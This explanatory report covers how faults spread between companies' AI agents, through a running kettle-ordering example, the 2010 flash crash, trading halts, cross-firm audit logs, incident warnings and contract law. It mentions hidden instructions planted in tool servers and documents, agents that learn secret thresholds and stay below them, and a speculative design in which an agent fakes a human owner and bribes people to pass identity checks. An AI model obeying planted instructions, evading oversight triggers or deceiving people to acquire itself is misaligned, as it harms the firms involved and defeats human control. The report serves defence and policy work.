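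FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives figures from the official findings. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. In total, traders reducing their positions for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 on balance, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000, so other traders had to absorb about 30,000. The algorithm accounted for less than half of the longer-term selling, so it was not the only source of pressure.

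The fall then spread from futures to shares through firms that profit from small price differences between related markets. These firms bought the cheap futures and sold baskets of shares, along with SPY, a fund that follows the same index. FOW reports that the E-mini fell 5% and SPY 6% in four and a half minutes. By then, the standing offers to buy SPY had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level. The firms connected the two markets by trading sensibly in both and, as in the electricity example, no faulty message passed between them.

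At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange operator CME automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds, using a mechanism called Stop Logic. Many traders leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When few buyers remain, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that Stop Logic exists to interrupt this chain. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. This gave buyers time to come in and stopped the fast traders from reselling to each other.

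Duffy (2010), the head of CME, told the Senate that the market reopened at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 in three minutes, a gain of almost 4%. CME had an interest in showing that its mechanism worked, but the SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the halt in their slides. The timing makes it plausible that the five-second halt helped, though a single event can't show what would have happened without it.

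The pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares were still in trouble. *SEC Issues Flash Crash Report*, by the law firm DWW, describes shares that had traded at around $60 falling to pennies, and argues that five seconds was too short to keep the fall from spreading. A longer pause might have helped, but shares traded on many competing venues, and the existing market-wide halt for shares did not trigger because the fall never reached its threshold.

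That evening, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level shortly before. They chose the 60% threshold after the event, so traders could not have known when they bought that a purchase at a 59% discount would stand and one at 61% would be cancelled.

CME Group (2010) called for uniform price limits and brief pauses across share markets. As a futures exchange, it was asking others to adopt the kind of rule it already had, but later reforms went in that direction. From June 2010, every American stock exchange had to pause trading in certain large shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013, a system called limit up-limit down began to replace this rule. It blocks trades outside a price band and pauses trading in a share that stays at the edge of its band.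 Regulators also revised the market-wide halt, so that a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops trading for 15 minutes and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

### What exchanges have that agents' dealings lack

The halt in E-mini trading worked quickly because all E-minis traded on one venue. Every trade was in the same product, and software could watch its price continuously. Traders reached the exchange through known firms, and two regulators could obtain records and require common rules. Even so, the share markets, which were spread over many venues, had no common pause for individual shares until after the crash.

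The kettle chain has no single venue. The retailer's agent writes directly to the manufacturer's agent, which books trucks elsewhere, and no operator sees both deals. A false stock figure doesn't make any public price drop. An operator could count orders instead, but orders can double because of either a fault or Christmas demand. The retailer, manufacturer and carrier might also be in three countries, in which case no regulator could set one rule for all of them.

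A halt can also do more harm between firms than in a futures market. Futures traders still hold the same contracts after a five-second pause, but a manufacturer whose dealings stop halfway may have steel on its production line, drivers waiting at the gate and no way to get paid.

### Stopping several platforms at once

Suppose agents on three marketplaces use the compromised tool server from the earlier example. One operator notices and halts its marketplace, but agents on the other two keep running the attackers' instructions. If companies let their agents use all three marketplaces, some of the halted traffic moves to the two still running.

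Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure, such as identity providers, large marketplaces or the registries from which companies download models. They consider the parts of a solution well understood. Financial markets have circuit breakers, software registries withdraw faulty releases, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to ordinary cyberattacks. But they reported in August 2026 that no standards body had brought the operators together to combine these parts for AI agents.

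They also found it unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the disruption such a halt causes. A florist that lost its Valentine's Day orders might sue the marketplace that stopped them, especially if the alarm turned out to be false. If the law stays unclear, operators therefore have a reason to wait for certainty, even though the fault may spread further in the meantime. Rival platforms might also worry that an agreement to stop trading together would breach competition law.

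Contracts could solve part of this. Each marketplace's terms could allow a 15-minute halt after a signed warning from another marketplace, and members could agree not to claim for losses if the operator acted in good faith. These terms wouldn't bind outsiders, such as the pharmacy wholesaler whose load stayed in the yard.

The platforms would also have to decide how many warnings should trigger a halt. Suppose there are three platforms, and each issues a false warning on 1% of days, independently of the others. If one warning stops all three, they halt needlessly on about 11 days a year, compared with about once in nine years if two are required. But if each platform has an 80% chance of detecting a real fault, the one-warning rule catches 99% of faults and the two-warning rule only 90%. The advantage of requiring two would shrink if the platforms bought the same monitoring software, because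 their false alarms would then tend to coincide.

Reid and colleagues argue that shared halts are easier to set up while agent markets are still forming. Companies that already depend on uninterrupted trading would probably resist a rule that lets competitors interrupt it.

### When a halt makes things worse

A halt can harm companies that had nothing to do with the fault. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes pausing only "non-essential" activity, but somebody has to define this beforehand, and a carrier's booking may look routine even if the truck is carrying medicine. It would be safer to copy the E-mini pause, which blocked new trades but let traders cancel or change orders. A marketplace could likewise stop new commitments but let companies cancel orders, deliver goods and pay for what they had received. It would still need to block payments that might be part of the fault.

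A halt can also push activity elsewhere. Suppose two marketplaces each receive 1,000 orders a minute, and both begin to slow trading at 2,000. If one shuts down and its customers' agents all move to the other, the second reaches its threshold even though nothing in it has failed. Agents might then move to a third marketplace and trigger its limit too, so the halts would spread even if the original fault had ended.

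In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had rules that slowed trading in a share after a large price move, while other venues could keep trading it. Slides by the SEC and CFTC list an increase in these slowdowns among the events of 6 May. This shows how venues can come to trade at different speeds during a crisis, but it doesn't show that the slowdowns made the crash worse.

The third danger is that people hurry to act before a halt begins, which economists call the magnet effect. The best-known example is from China's stock market. A rule that took effect on 1 January 2016 tied trading halts to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. A 5% move in the index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end it for the day.

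On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading paused. The fall reached 7% within ten minutes of reopening, and the market closed. On 7 January, the index fell 5% soon after the opening, and trading paused again. The fall reached 7% a couple of minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule from the next day.

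The gap between the two thresholds probably contributed. Once the market had fallen 5%, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them selling until the next day. The 15-minute pause gave everyone time to realise this. If enough of them then sold early to avoid the closure, their selling would cause it.

But two bad days don't prove that the rule caused the rush. Investors were already worried about China's economy and its falling currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire. Share prices also kept falling after the authorities dropped the rule, and the index ended January about a fifth lower than it started.

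American experience suggests that the design matters. In March 2020, 7% falls halted share trading on four days. Each time, the market reopened after 15 minutes and did not reach the 13% threshold that day. The wider gap between thresholds may have given investors less reason to hurry, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

Agents could produce a magnet effect too. Suppose a marketplace announces that it will close if orders reach 5,000 a minute. As orders approach that rate, an agent told to secure Christmas stock has good reason to order immediately. If 500 agents reason this way, they cause the closure, and unlike human investors, they could do it within seconds.

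### Secret or published thresholds

Tomašev and colleagues favour hidden triggers that change over time. They expect advanced agents to learn any fixed threshold and stay just below it, for example by spreading a burst of transactions over a longer period. They compare hidden triggers to financial audits, in which a company doesn't know exactly what the auditor will examine. Reid and colleagues also recommend hiding the triggers that protect shared resources. A hidden threshold might also reduce the magnet effect, since nobody would know exactly when the market was about to close.

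Keeping a limit secret doesn't offer much protection by itself, because agents can experiment. If a fixed limit lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000 orders an hour, an agent can find it in ten tests by halving the range each time, as long as it can see whether the platform slows it down. To prevent this, the platform would have to change the limit often or make its response hard to observe.

Unpredictable rules also hurt honest companies. A retailer can't plan its Christmas orders around a limit it doesn't know, and can't tell whether the marketplace applied the limit fairly. A marketplace operator that sells its own kettles could halt a rival and blame a secret trigger. Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that people or agents who gained control of a market's central safety systems could disable them or use them as weapons.

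Whether to disclose a threshold could depend on its purpose. A retailer loses little by telling suppliers its order caps if they are meant to catch errors such as those from a stale stock database, because these errors don't adapt to stay below a known limit. Suppliers can then plan around the caps. A platform looking for fraud or collusion has more reason to hide its triggers, as long as an independent auditor can inspect them.

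For a full market halt, an operator could publish the stages of the halt and a range, such as 4,000 to 6,000 orders a minute, and pick a new secret threshold within that range each day. The auditor could check afterwards that the operator had kept to each day's threshold. Agents might still rush to trade as activity approached 4,000 orders a minute, so the operator would have to test whether the range spread out the rush or only made it start earlier.

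## Tracing a fault across firms and warning the others

A cap or a halt might have stopped the kettle orders after the second or third. The companies would still have to work out what had happened and who else needed to know, and each would start with its own log. The retailer's log shows that its purchasing agent read a stock figure of 40 kettles every hour and placed ten orders. The manufacturer's log lists ten orders with valid credentials, ten acceptances and twenty truck bookings. The carrier's log lists the twenty bookings and a pharmacy wholesaler's load that stayed in the yard.

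The log entries are all accurate, but nobody can reconstruct the fault from them. The retailer doesn't appear in the carrier's log, and the stock figure doesn't appear in the manufacturer's. The retailer files its entries under purchase order numbers, the manufacturer under A2A task identifiers and the carrier under booking numbers. Their clocks may also differ by a few minutes. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, meaning that the companies have the records but can't link them to one another's.

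*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, should keep audit trails coherent across organisations. The kettle chain has no such operator, so the companies have to agree in advance on how their records will fit together.

### What a joined record needs

Each entry has to identify the company behind the agent. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that every company run its own certificate authority, which issues digital identity certificates to its agents. Two companies exchange their authorities' public keys before they trade. When the purchasing agent signs an order, the manufacturer can check that the retailer vouches for that agent. The manufacturer rejects any certificate that one company's authority issued to another company's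 agent.

In simulated tests, these checks stopped every attempt to use a certificate from an outside authority. They made almost no difference against hidden instructions, which the system stopped in 52% of trials with all checks on and 51% with none. A verified identity shows whose agent placed an order, but an outsider may still have caused the agent to place it.

The entries also need a common reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each A2A log entry include one identifier for the whole workflow and another for the task that led to the current task. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) makes the link harder to fake by including a hash of the entry that led to the request. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a record that changes if anyone alters the record. The carrier's booking would contain the hash of the manufacturer's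 acceptance, which would contain the hash of the retailer's order. An investigator could then trace a truck booking back to a stock reading.

The reference has to point to one exact record. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) tested this with a simulated insurance claim that referred to a particular MRI result. When they substituted an earlier, genuine result from the same case, their software rejected the claim. In the kettle chain, a check like this would stop the manufacturer from using Monday's order to justify Tuesday's trucks.

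Each company then signs its own part of the record. If every entry also contains the fingerprint of the one before, nobody can change or remove an old entry without breaking the chain. In tests on synthetic records, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion and reordering. Recording an event typically took about 48 millionths of a second, so speed is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The researchers also publish a fingerprint of each batch of entries on a public blockchain, which prevents a company from quietly replacing its whole log later.

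Companies also have to keep their old public keys and record when each was valid. Otherwise, in a dispute two years later, the manufacturer might be unable to check a signature the retailer made with a key it has since replaced.

### Tags that travel with the data

The entries described so far show that one order led to another, but not why the agent placed the first. Origin tags can help explain that. In a technique called taint tracing, software tags each piece of data with its source and keeps the tag attached as the data moves from agent to agent.

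Each kettle order could carry the tag "stock count, retailer's warehouse database, last updated 6 p.m." The manufacturer's software could then detect that ten orders placed over ten hours all depended on one count. The tag must include the time of the last update, because if it gave only the time at which the agent read the figure, each order would seem to be based on a new count.

Tags can also restrict what an agent does. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes tagging a message's content with its verified sender. The receiving agent keeps this tag in its memory and in anything it derives from the message, and software checks the tag before any protected action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys several research systems that apply similar rules inside agents.

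The tags are hard to preserve because language models paraphrase and combine what they read, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains. Software could instead treat everything an agent writes after reading an outside document as untrusted. But then, after reading a single product sheet, the purchasing agent couldn't place any more orders that day.

This also conflicts with a defence that Reid and colleagues recommend, in which an intermediate layer paraphrases incoming text to disrupt hidden instructions. A company that wants both would need ordinary software to copy the tag from the original text to the paraphrase.

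Tags can also disappear when an agent restarts. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent saved a financial forecast in one session and used it in a report in another. A tracking system that kept labels only for the first session missed the connection, while one that stored them with the data found it. The kettle manufacturer would likewise have to store the retailer's tag with the order and include it in the truck booking.

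### What a signature proves

Suppose the retailer signs a statement at 3 a.m. that it has 40 kettles left, although a delivery the evening before brought in 2,000. The valid signature shows that somebody with the retailer's key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. Unless a thief had the key, the retailer can't credibly deny making the statement, but the statement is still false. Reid and colleagues likewise note that signing a log commits a company to the accuracy of its record but doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

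Alshammari and Bahsi distinguish what each kind of evidence can support. The table applies their distinctions to one kettle order.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's signature on the order | The retailer's agent sent this exact order | Whether the order arrived, and whether the stock was low |
| Entry in a signed log | The log contained the order at a certain point | Whether the manufacturer received it |
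| Manufacturer's signed receipt | The manufacturer says it received the order | Whether it made or shipped any kettles |
| Chain of signed delegations | The agent had authority to order | Whether anyone still wanted the kettles |

A purchase can therefore be wrong even when every signature is valid. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that signed payment authorisations don't show whether the goods in the basket matched the buyer's request. If the head of buying wanted stovetop kettles and the agent ordered electric ones, every signature would still be valid.

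A log can also be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues protect events that reach their recorder, but don't guarantee that every event does. They also warn that once an intruder controls the computer running the agent, new entries may be false, although earlier ones remain protected.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes getting evidence from the other side of each transaction. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. In the kettle case, the manufacturer would have issued ten receipts overnight. Ordinary software at the retailer could have counted them and alerted someone, even if the purchasing agent's log was wrong.

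Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with whoever runs the agent, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A large retailer could demand receipts in its supply contracts, but a small one probably couldn't.

It is much harder to reconstruct events that nobody recorded. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing or detached logs as normal when several parties run agents, and tests a way to work out which agent wrote what. With all identity information removed, the method attributed only 21% to 24% of the material correctly, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives tested. That would still be a poor basis for deciding which firm should pay for an incident.

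### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Companies have good reasons not to share their logs. The combined logs from the kettle chain would reveal prices, order volumes and which carrier the manufacturer uses. They would also give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

One solution is to share fingerprints and keep the content private, as Nguyen and Husain do in their log. This protects short values such as prices only weakly. A rival that suspects a price between $10 and $30 can compute the fingerprints of all 2,001 possible prices and look for a match. The retailer can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the price before computing the fingerprint.

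Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key. An investigator who needs to see ten orders gets ten keys, which open nothing else. But another key opens a whole batch of events, and a court could order the company to hand it over. Times and tool names also remain readable, so a rival that obtained the encrypted records could count the retailer's orders without any key.

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) works through a case in which an airline books stranded passengers into three competing hotels, none of which may see another's terms. This rule split the shared record into three two-party records, which only the airline could connect. Eberhardt and Habiba found no demonstrated advantage of these records over ordinary two-party messages carrying the same evidence.

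Rules about what an agent may reveal also work better for some facts than for others. The airline can safely let its agent reveal how many rooms it needs. A counter-offer is harder to control because the airline bases its price partly on the other hotels' offers, so the price reveals something about them.

Linked two-party records may still be enough to trace a fault. Under European food law, each business must be able to identify its direct suppliers and the businesses it supplies, and investigators follow the chain from one to the next. The kettle companies could do the same without showing the retailer which carrier the manufacturer uses. However, the search is slower than reading one shared log, and a company that refuses to cooperate breaks the chain.

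Selective disclosure gives little protection against lawsuits, because a court can demand the rest of the record. Lawyers might therefore advise their clients to record less. American law deals with a similar problem in aviation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from damages suits, although the underlying facts can still be presented in court. Investigations of agent incidents seem to have no equivalent protection.

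### A warning procedure

The retailer shouldn't wait for a full investigation before warning its partners. Reid and colleagues recommend that shared agreements require members to report incidents to each other, because otherwise every company has to discover the fault for itself. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a joint response plan for data leaks. A plan for the kettle chain could also cover wrong orders, and might work as follows.

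Each company gives its partners a phone number that someone answers at night and an address for automatic warnings. Neither should depend on the trading agents, since a compromised agent could delay or rewrite a warning. The retailer warns the manufacturer, which warns the carrier.

This relay can be too slow. If each company takes ten minutes to read a warning and pass it on, a fault that moves to another company every 30 seconds makes 20 hops in the time the warning takes to make one. Companies on a shared platform could instead send the warning to the operator, which would pass it to every member at once.

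**What to send.** The manufacturer needs to know which orders are in doubt, not why the database stopped. A useful warning might read: "Treat our ten kettle orders placed after 6 p.m. as unconfirmed. The stock count was out of date, and we don't yet know whether other products were affected." It would also include the transaction references, a contact and the time of the next update. If the fault is a hidden instruction, the retailer should send a fingerprint of the infected document without its text, because an agent that read the warning might obey the instruction.

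With origin tags, the manufacturer can suspend only the orders that depended on the 6 p.m. count and keep making the retailer's other goods. Without them, it may have to suspend everything the purchasing agent sent that night. Either way, it should still accept cancellations.

A rival could forge a warning, so the retailer should sign its warnings with a key that its agents can't use. The manufacturer should then confirm the warning by calling the number it received when the companies signed their contract, not a number in the warning. It can hold the orders for 30 minutes while it checks, and release them if nobody at the retailer confirms the problem. It should not cancel orders or stop a production line until the retailer confirms the problem.

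The retailer can declare that its database works again, but it can't know whether the carrier has cancelled the trucks, so each company should lift its own holds after its own checks. A coordinator named in the contract would close the incident only after every warned company had replied. The all-clear needs the same authentication as the warning, because an attacker would benefit from ending the response early. In an open environment, there may be nobody with the authority to declare the whole incident over.

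### What emergency response teams already do

Computer security teams have dealt with versions of these problems since 1988. That year the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Many sites disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from emails explaining how to stop the worm. The American government then funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to coordinate responses to such incidents.

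There are now hundreds of these teams. FIRST, their international association, helps members find each other's contact details and maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share a warning. Red restricts it to the people in the exchange, and clear allows anyone to see it. Many industries also have an information-sharing body, such as the one banks set up in 1999, where members can report attacks anonymously.

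The kettle companies could copy most of this, particularly the contact lists prepared in advance and the sharing labels. But anonymity wouldn't work, because the manufacturer has to know whose orders to hold. The warnings would differ too. Security teams often share signs of an attack that any company can look for, such as the address of a malicious server. Valid kettle orders contain no such sign, so the retailer has to identify the affected transactions and the companies that received them.

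An emergency team might also consider ten unwanted orders a commercial problem and decline to help, though it would probably want to know if a hidden instruction had caused them. The retailer may not be able to determine the cause in the first hour, so it makes sense to use one procedure for both cases.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Most incident reporting laws require firms to report to an authority. Some also require them to notify customers or others affected, but none of the rules below clearly requires the retailer to warn its manufacturer.

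| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | Notice to affected companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, for serious incidents | 15 days, or 2 to 10 for the gravest cases | No general duty, though a company using the system must tell its provider |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers, for serious incidents | Without undue delay | No |
| EU financial resilience rules (DORA) | Banks, payment firms and insurers, for major IT incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Yes, to clients whose financial interests it affects |
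| EU network security rules (NIS2) | Medium and large companies in listed sectors, for significant incidents | 24 hours | Where appropriate, to recipients of the service |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models, for critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of large frontier models, for safety incidents | 72 hours, but only from January 2027 | No |
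| State data-breach laws | Businesses that hold personal data | Varies | Yes, usually to the people affected and to a company whose data the business held |

The AI Act's duty for high-risk systems has had little practical effect so far. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Even once the rules apply, an agent that buys kettles probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

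*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) found another gap in the draft guidelines for this duty. The draft assumed that a single system causes an incident in a single event. In a cascade, several systems contribute and the harm builds up over many events, so each provider might conclude that it had nothing to report.

The reporting duty on developers of powerful general-purpose models already applies. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Even when an incident is reported, the report goes to the authorities, so the other organisations the agents reached would have to learn about it some other way.

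The European financial and network rules come closer to a warning system, but they mostly protect customers. In the kettle chain, the fault travels from the retailer to its supplier, the manufacturer. The payment provider falls under the financial rules, but it might have nothing to report if its own systems correctly paid for ten valid orders. The network rules cover makers of electrical equipment, so an EU kettle manufacturer with 50 or more employees would probably have to report a significant incident of its own, while an ordinary kitchen shop probably wouldn't.

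American breach laws contain the clearest duty to tell another business. In California, for example, a company that holds personal data for someone else must notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach. The duty wouldn't apply to the kettle orders, because they exposed no personal data.

All these deadlines are long compared with the speed of agents. In the earlier branching example, a fault reached most of a 500-company market within ten minutes. At 30 seconds per hop, a fault could make 480 hops within DORA's four-hour deadline. The deadlines also generally start only when a company learns of the incident or classifies it, and OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents. Reports required by law can help investigators and warn people about slower faults, but trading partners that want notice within minutes have to write it into their contracts.

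### Practising together

A company can test its own agent, but it can't test how the agent's mistakes would affect a partner whose systems it can't see. Reid and colleagues propose shared test environments in which companies run their agents against each other under realistic conditions. They also recommend deliberately compromising one agent to see whether the fault spreads, which tests of single agents can't reliably show.

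The kettle companies could run such an exercise by freezing a copy of the retailer's stock database and starting all three agents. They could measure how many false orders the manufacturer accepts, how many trucks it books, and how long the retailer takes to notice. They could then ask an investigator to trace the fault using only the joined records. If the investigator can trace a truck back to the manufacturer's order but no further, the companies know which reference is missing.

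The exercise should include the people too. Someone could call the manufacturer's emergency number at 3 a.m., send one genuine and one forged warning, and check which orders the staff hold. Governments already run similar exercises for cyberattacks. The EU's cybersecurity agency organises Cyber Europe, in which public bodies and companies practise responding to a simulated crisis.

Dealings with unknown counterparties are harder to test. Reid and colleagues suggest simulating the counterparties, perhaps with copies of a company's own agent. But a copy is likely to misunderstand things in the same way as the original, so the test could miss a disagreement over what "deadline" means. Companies may also behave better in an exercise than when a false alarm would cost them a day's sales.

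Even if the companies run 20 exercises with randomly chosen faults and the warning arrives in time in all of them, it could still fail to do so in up to about 14% of such cases, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the agents that took part. If the manufacturer's vendor replaces the model a month later, the companies should repeat at least the frozen-database test.

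## Who is bound by an agent's deal and what can be undone

Suppose the companies have traced the ten kettle orders to the stale stock count. The retailer wanted the first order but not the other nine, which come to 18,000 kettles and $324,000. No person at either company looked at the orders that night, so the retailer might argue that nobody agreed to buy the extra kettles. In most of the United States, that argument would probably fail.

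### When software concludes the contract

The American rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, wrote in 1999 for state legislatures to enact. Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* contains the same rule. An "electronic agent" is any program that acts without human review. The drafters gave the example of a car maker whose computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and processes the shipment. The kettle orders fit that description closely.

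Section 14 removes only the objection that no human took part, so the retailer can still argue fraud or mistake. As for who is bound, the drafters described an electronic agent as a tool and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

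In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which is accompanied by a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated action. If they have not agreed, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The retailer deployed the purchasing agent, chose its limits and would receive the kettles, so the orders would be the retailer's even if another company supplied the model. The retailer could not escape attribution merely because it did not expect the orders. But attribution only identifies the person behind an action, and other law determines what that person owes.

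The Model Law is a proposal to legislatures, and the UN General Assembly's recommendation of it in December 2024 created no binding rule. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of enactments, dated 1 September, has no column for the Model Law, so it doesn't show whether any country has enacted it. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, expect legislation to take time. They are drafting terms for the European Law Institute (ELI), together with UNCITRAL, that companies could put in their contracts meanwhile.

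| Text | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | Law in every American state and the District of Columbia, except New York | Parties that have agreed to deal electronically |
| E-SIGN Act | American federal law | Parties throughout the country, including New York |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Model text | Nobody, unless a country enacts it |
| Commonwealth Model Law | Model text | Nobody, unless a country enacts it |
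| ELI terms | Working draft that the institute has not approved | Companies that adopt them in a contract |

The list of UETA states comes from *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a page by the law firm Proskauer. The E-SIGN Act fills much of the gap in New York because it stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

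### When the person who gave authority has gone

Agency law deals with people who act for others. Its best-known American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It isn't legislation, but courts often follow it. It defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. The retailer's head of buying is therefore its agent in law. The purchasing agent is not, because a program can't agree to anything, and the Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

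When the head of buying resigns, her own authority ends, but the retailer still exists, so it normally remains bound by the orders its purchasing agent keeps placing. It would often be bound even by an order she placed herself the next day, because a supplier that reasonably believes she still has the job can rely on her apparent authority. To prevent this, the retailer has to tell its suppliers that she has left. To stop being bound by the purchasing agent's orders, it has to withdraw the agent's authority in its own systems and tell suppliers that it has done so.

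The death of an individual principal is different, because the person who would be bound no longer exists. In the earlier example, a florist died on a Saturday and her agent ordered roses on Monday. Under the Restatement, a principal's death ends a human agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. The death affects the grower only once the grower has notice. So if a human assistant had ordered the roses before hearing of the death, the florist's estate would probably have to pay. An older rule, still influential in some legal systems, ended authority at the moment of death even if nobody knew.

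Neither rule fits software well. The florist's ordering agent is not an agent in the Restatement's sense, and it is unclear what giving it notice of a death would mean. A court could apply the rule on notice by analogy and protect the grower until somebody told the grower about the death. It could also treat Monday's order as a new offer, which a dead person can't make, or as a delivery under a standing contract the florist made while alive, which would usually bind her estate. Whether the estate or the grower bears the loss on the roses could therefore depend on whether the florist and the grower had a standing contract.

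The florist and the grower could settle this in advance at little cost. Their contract could make the florist's estate pay for flowers cut before the grower learns of the death, and suspend weekly orders if no person has confirmed them for a month. A month has only four or five orders, so the estate would owe little.

### An imagined standard for inheriting agents

In *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (August 2026), Hu and Fangting imagine a harder case, in which nobody can switch the agent off. The paper is a work of speculative design, which uses invented objects to explore possible futures. The object here is a fictional technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir.

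In the fiction, a registry confirms the owner's death and the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does nothing, verified humans vote on a new steward. If too few of them vote, the agent passes to a common fund, much as property with no heir passes to the state.

Hu and Fangting then attack their own design, with language models helping to play both sides. Thieves could forge a death to take over a living person's agents, or hide a real death and keep collecting the income. A system that transfers valuable agents when somebody dies also gives people a reason to kill. Stronger checks on deaths help, but in the last stage of the exercise an agent invents a human owner and pays people to pass the identity checks so that it can inherit itself.

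This shows how such a rule might fail, but it is no evidence that anyone will adopt it or that agents will behave this way. It also depends on an unusual setting, whereas the florist's agent runs on an ordinary account that a bank, a software supplier or an executor can close. Some details would still be useful for ordinary agents, especially naming a successor in advance and leaving time to challenge a report of death. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) is a companion design for agents that deliberately carry out a dead person's wishes. It makes the challenge period longer when the evidence of death is weaker, and cancels the process if the owner is alive and replies.

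### Orders that nobody expected

The kettle retailer is alive and has a different complaint, namely that it never wanted the orders. UNCITRAL offers countries an optional article for such cases. The manufacturer could not rely on an order if both of these conditions held:

- The retailer could not reasonably have expected its system to place the order.
- The manufacturer knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect it.

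The article covers programming errors and outside interference as well as the unpredictable output of a language model. But a database that stops updating is a common fault, so the manufacturer could argue that the retailer should have expected repeated orders. As for the other condition, a second order for 2,000 kettles in November looks like Christmas demand, while a tenth order before morning would make most sellers suspicious. A court might therefore hold the retailer to the earlier orders and release it from the later ones.

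The draft ELI terms let companies choose their own definition of an unexpected outcome, and the choice could decide the kettle dispute. One option covers only actions outside the purposes and limits in the contract. Each kettle order was below $50,000 and went to an approved supplier, so under this definition the retailer would probably have to pay. Another is based on what the parties could reasonably expect given the system and its purpose, which would help the retailer with the later orders. A third is based on whether the action matched the settings and objectives the user gave its own system. The result would then depend on whether the head of buying told the agent to order at a certain stock level or to avoid running out.

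Companies also have to choose what happens after an unexpected order. Under one version, the retailer is bound unless it promptly tells the manufacturer that it rejects the order. Under another, the retailer can either confirm the order or reject it. This is convenient, but the retailer could keep the nine orders if the price of kettles rose overnight and reject them if it fell. A manufacturer should accept this version only with a short deadline.

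### Quoine and the trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes between trading programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 was a trading firm whose software bought and sold there without human involvement.

On 19 April 2017, one unit of the currency ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin. The exchange Quoine had changed some passwords but had not updated all the software that used them. As a result, a program that supplied the exchange with ether prices from other markets stopped working, and most offers disappeared from the order book. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

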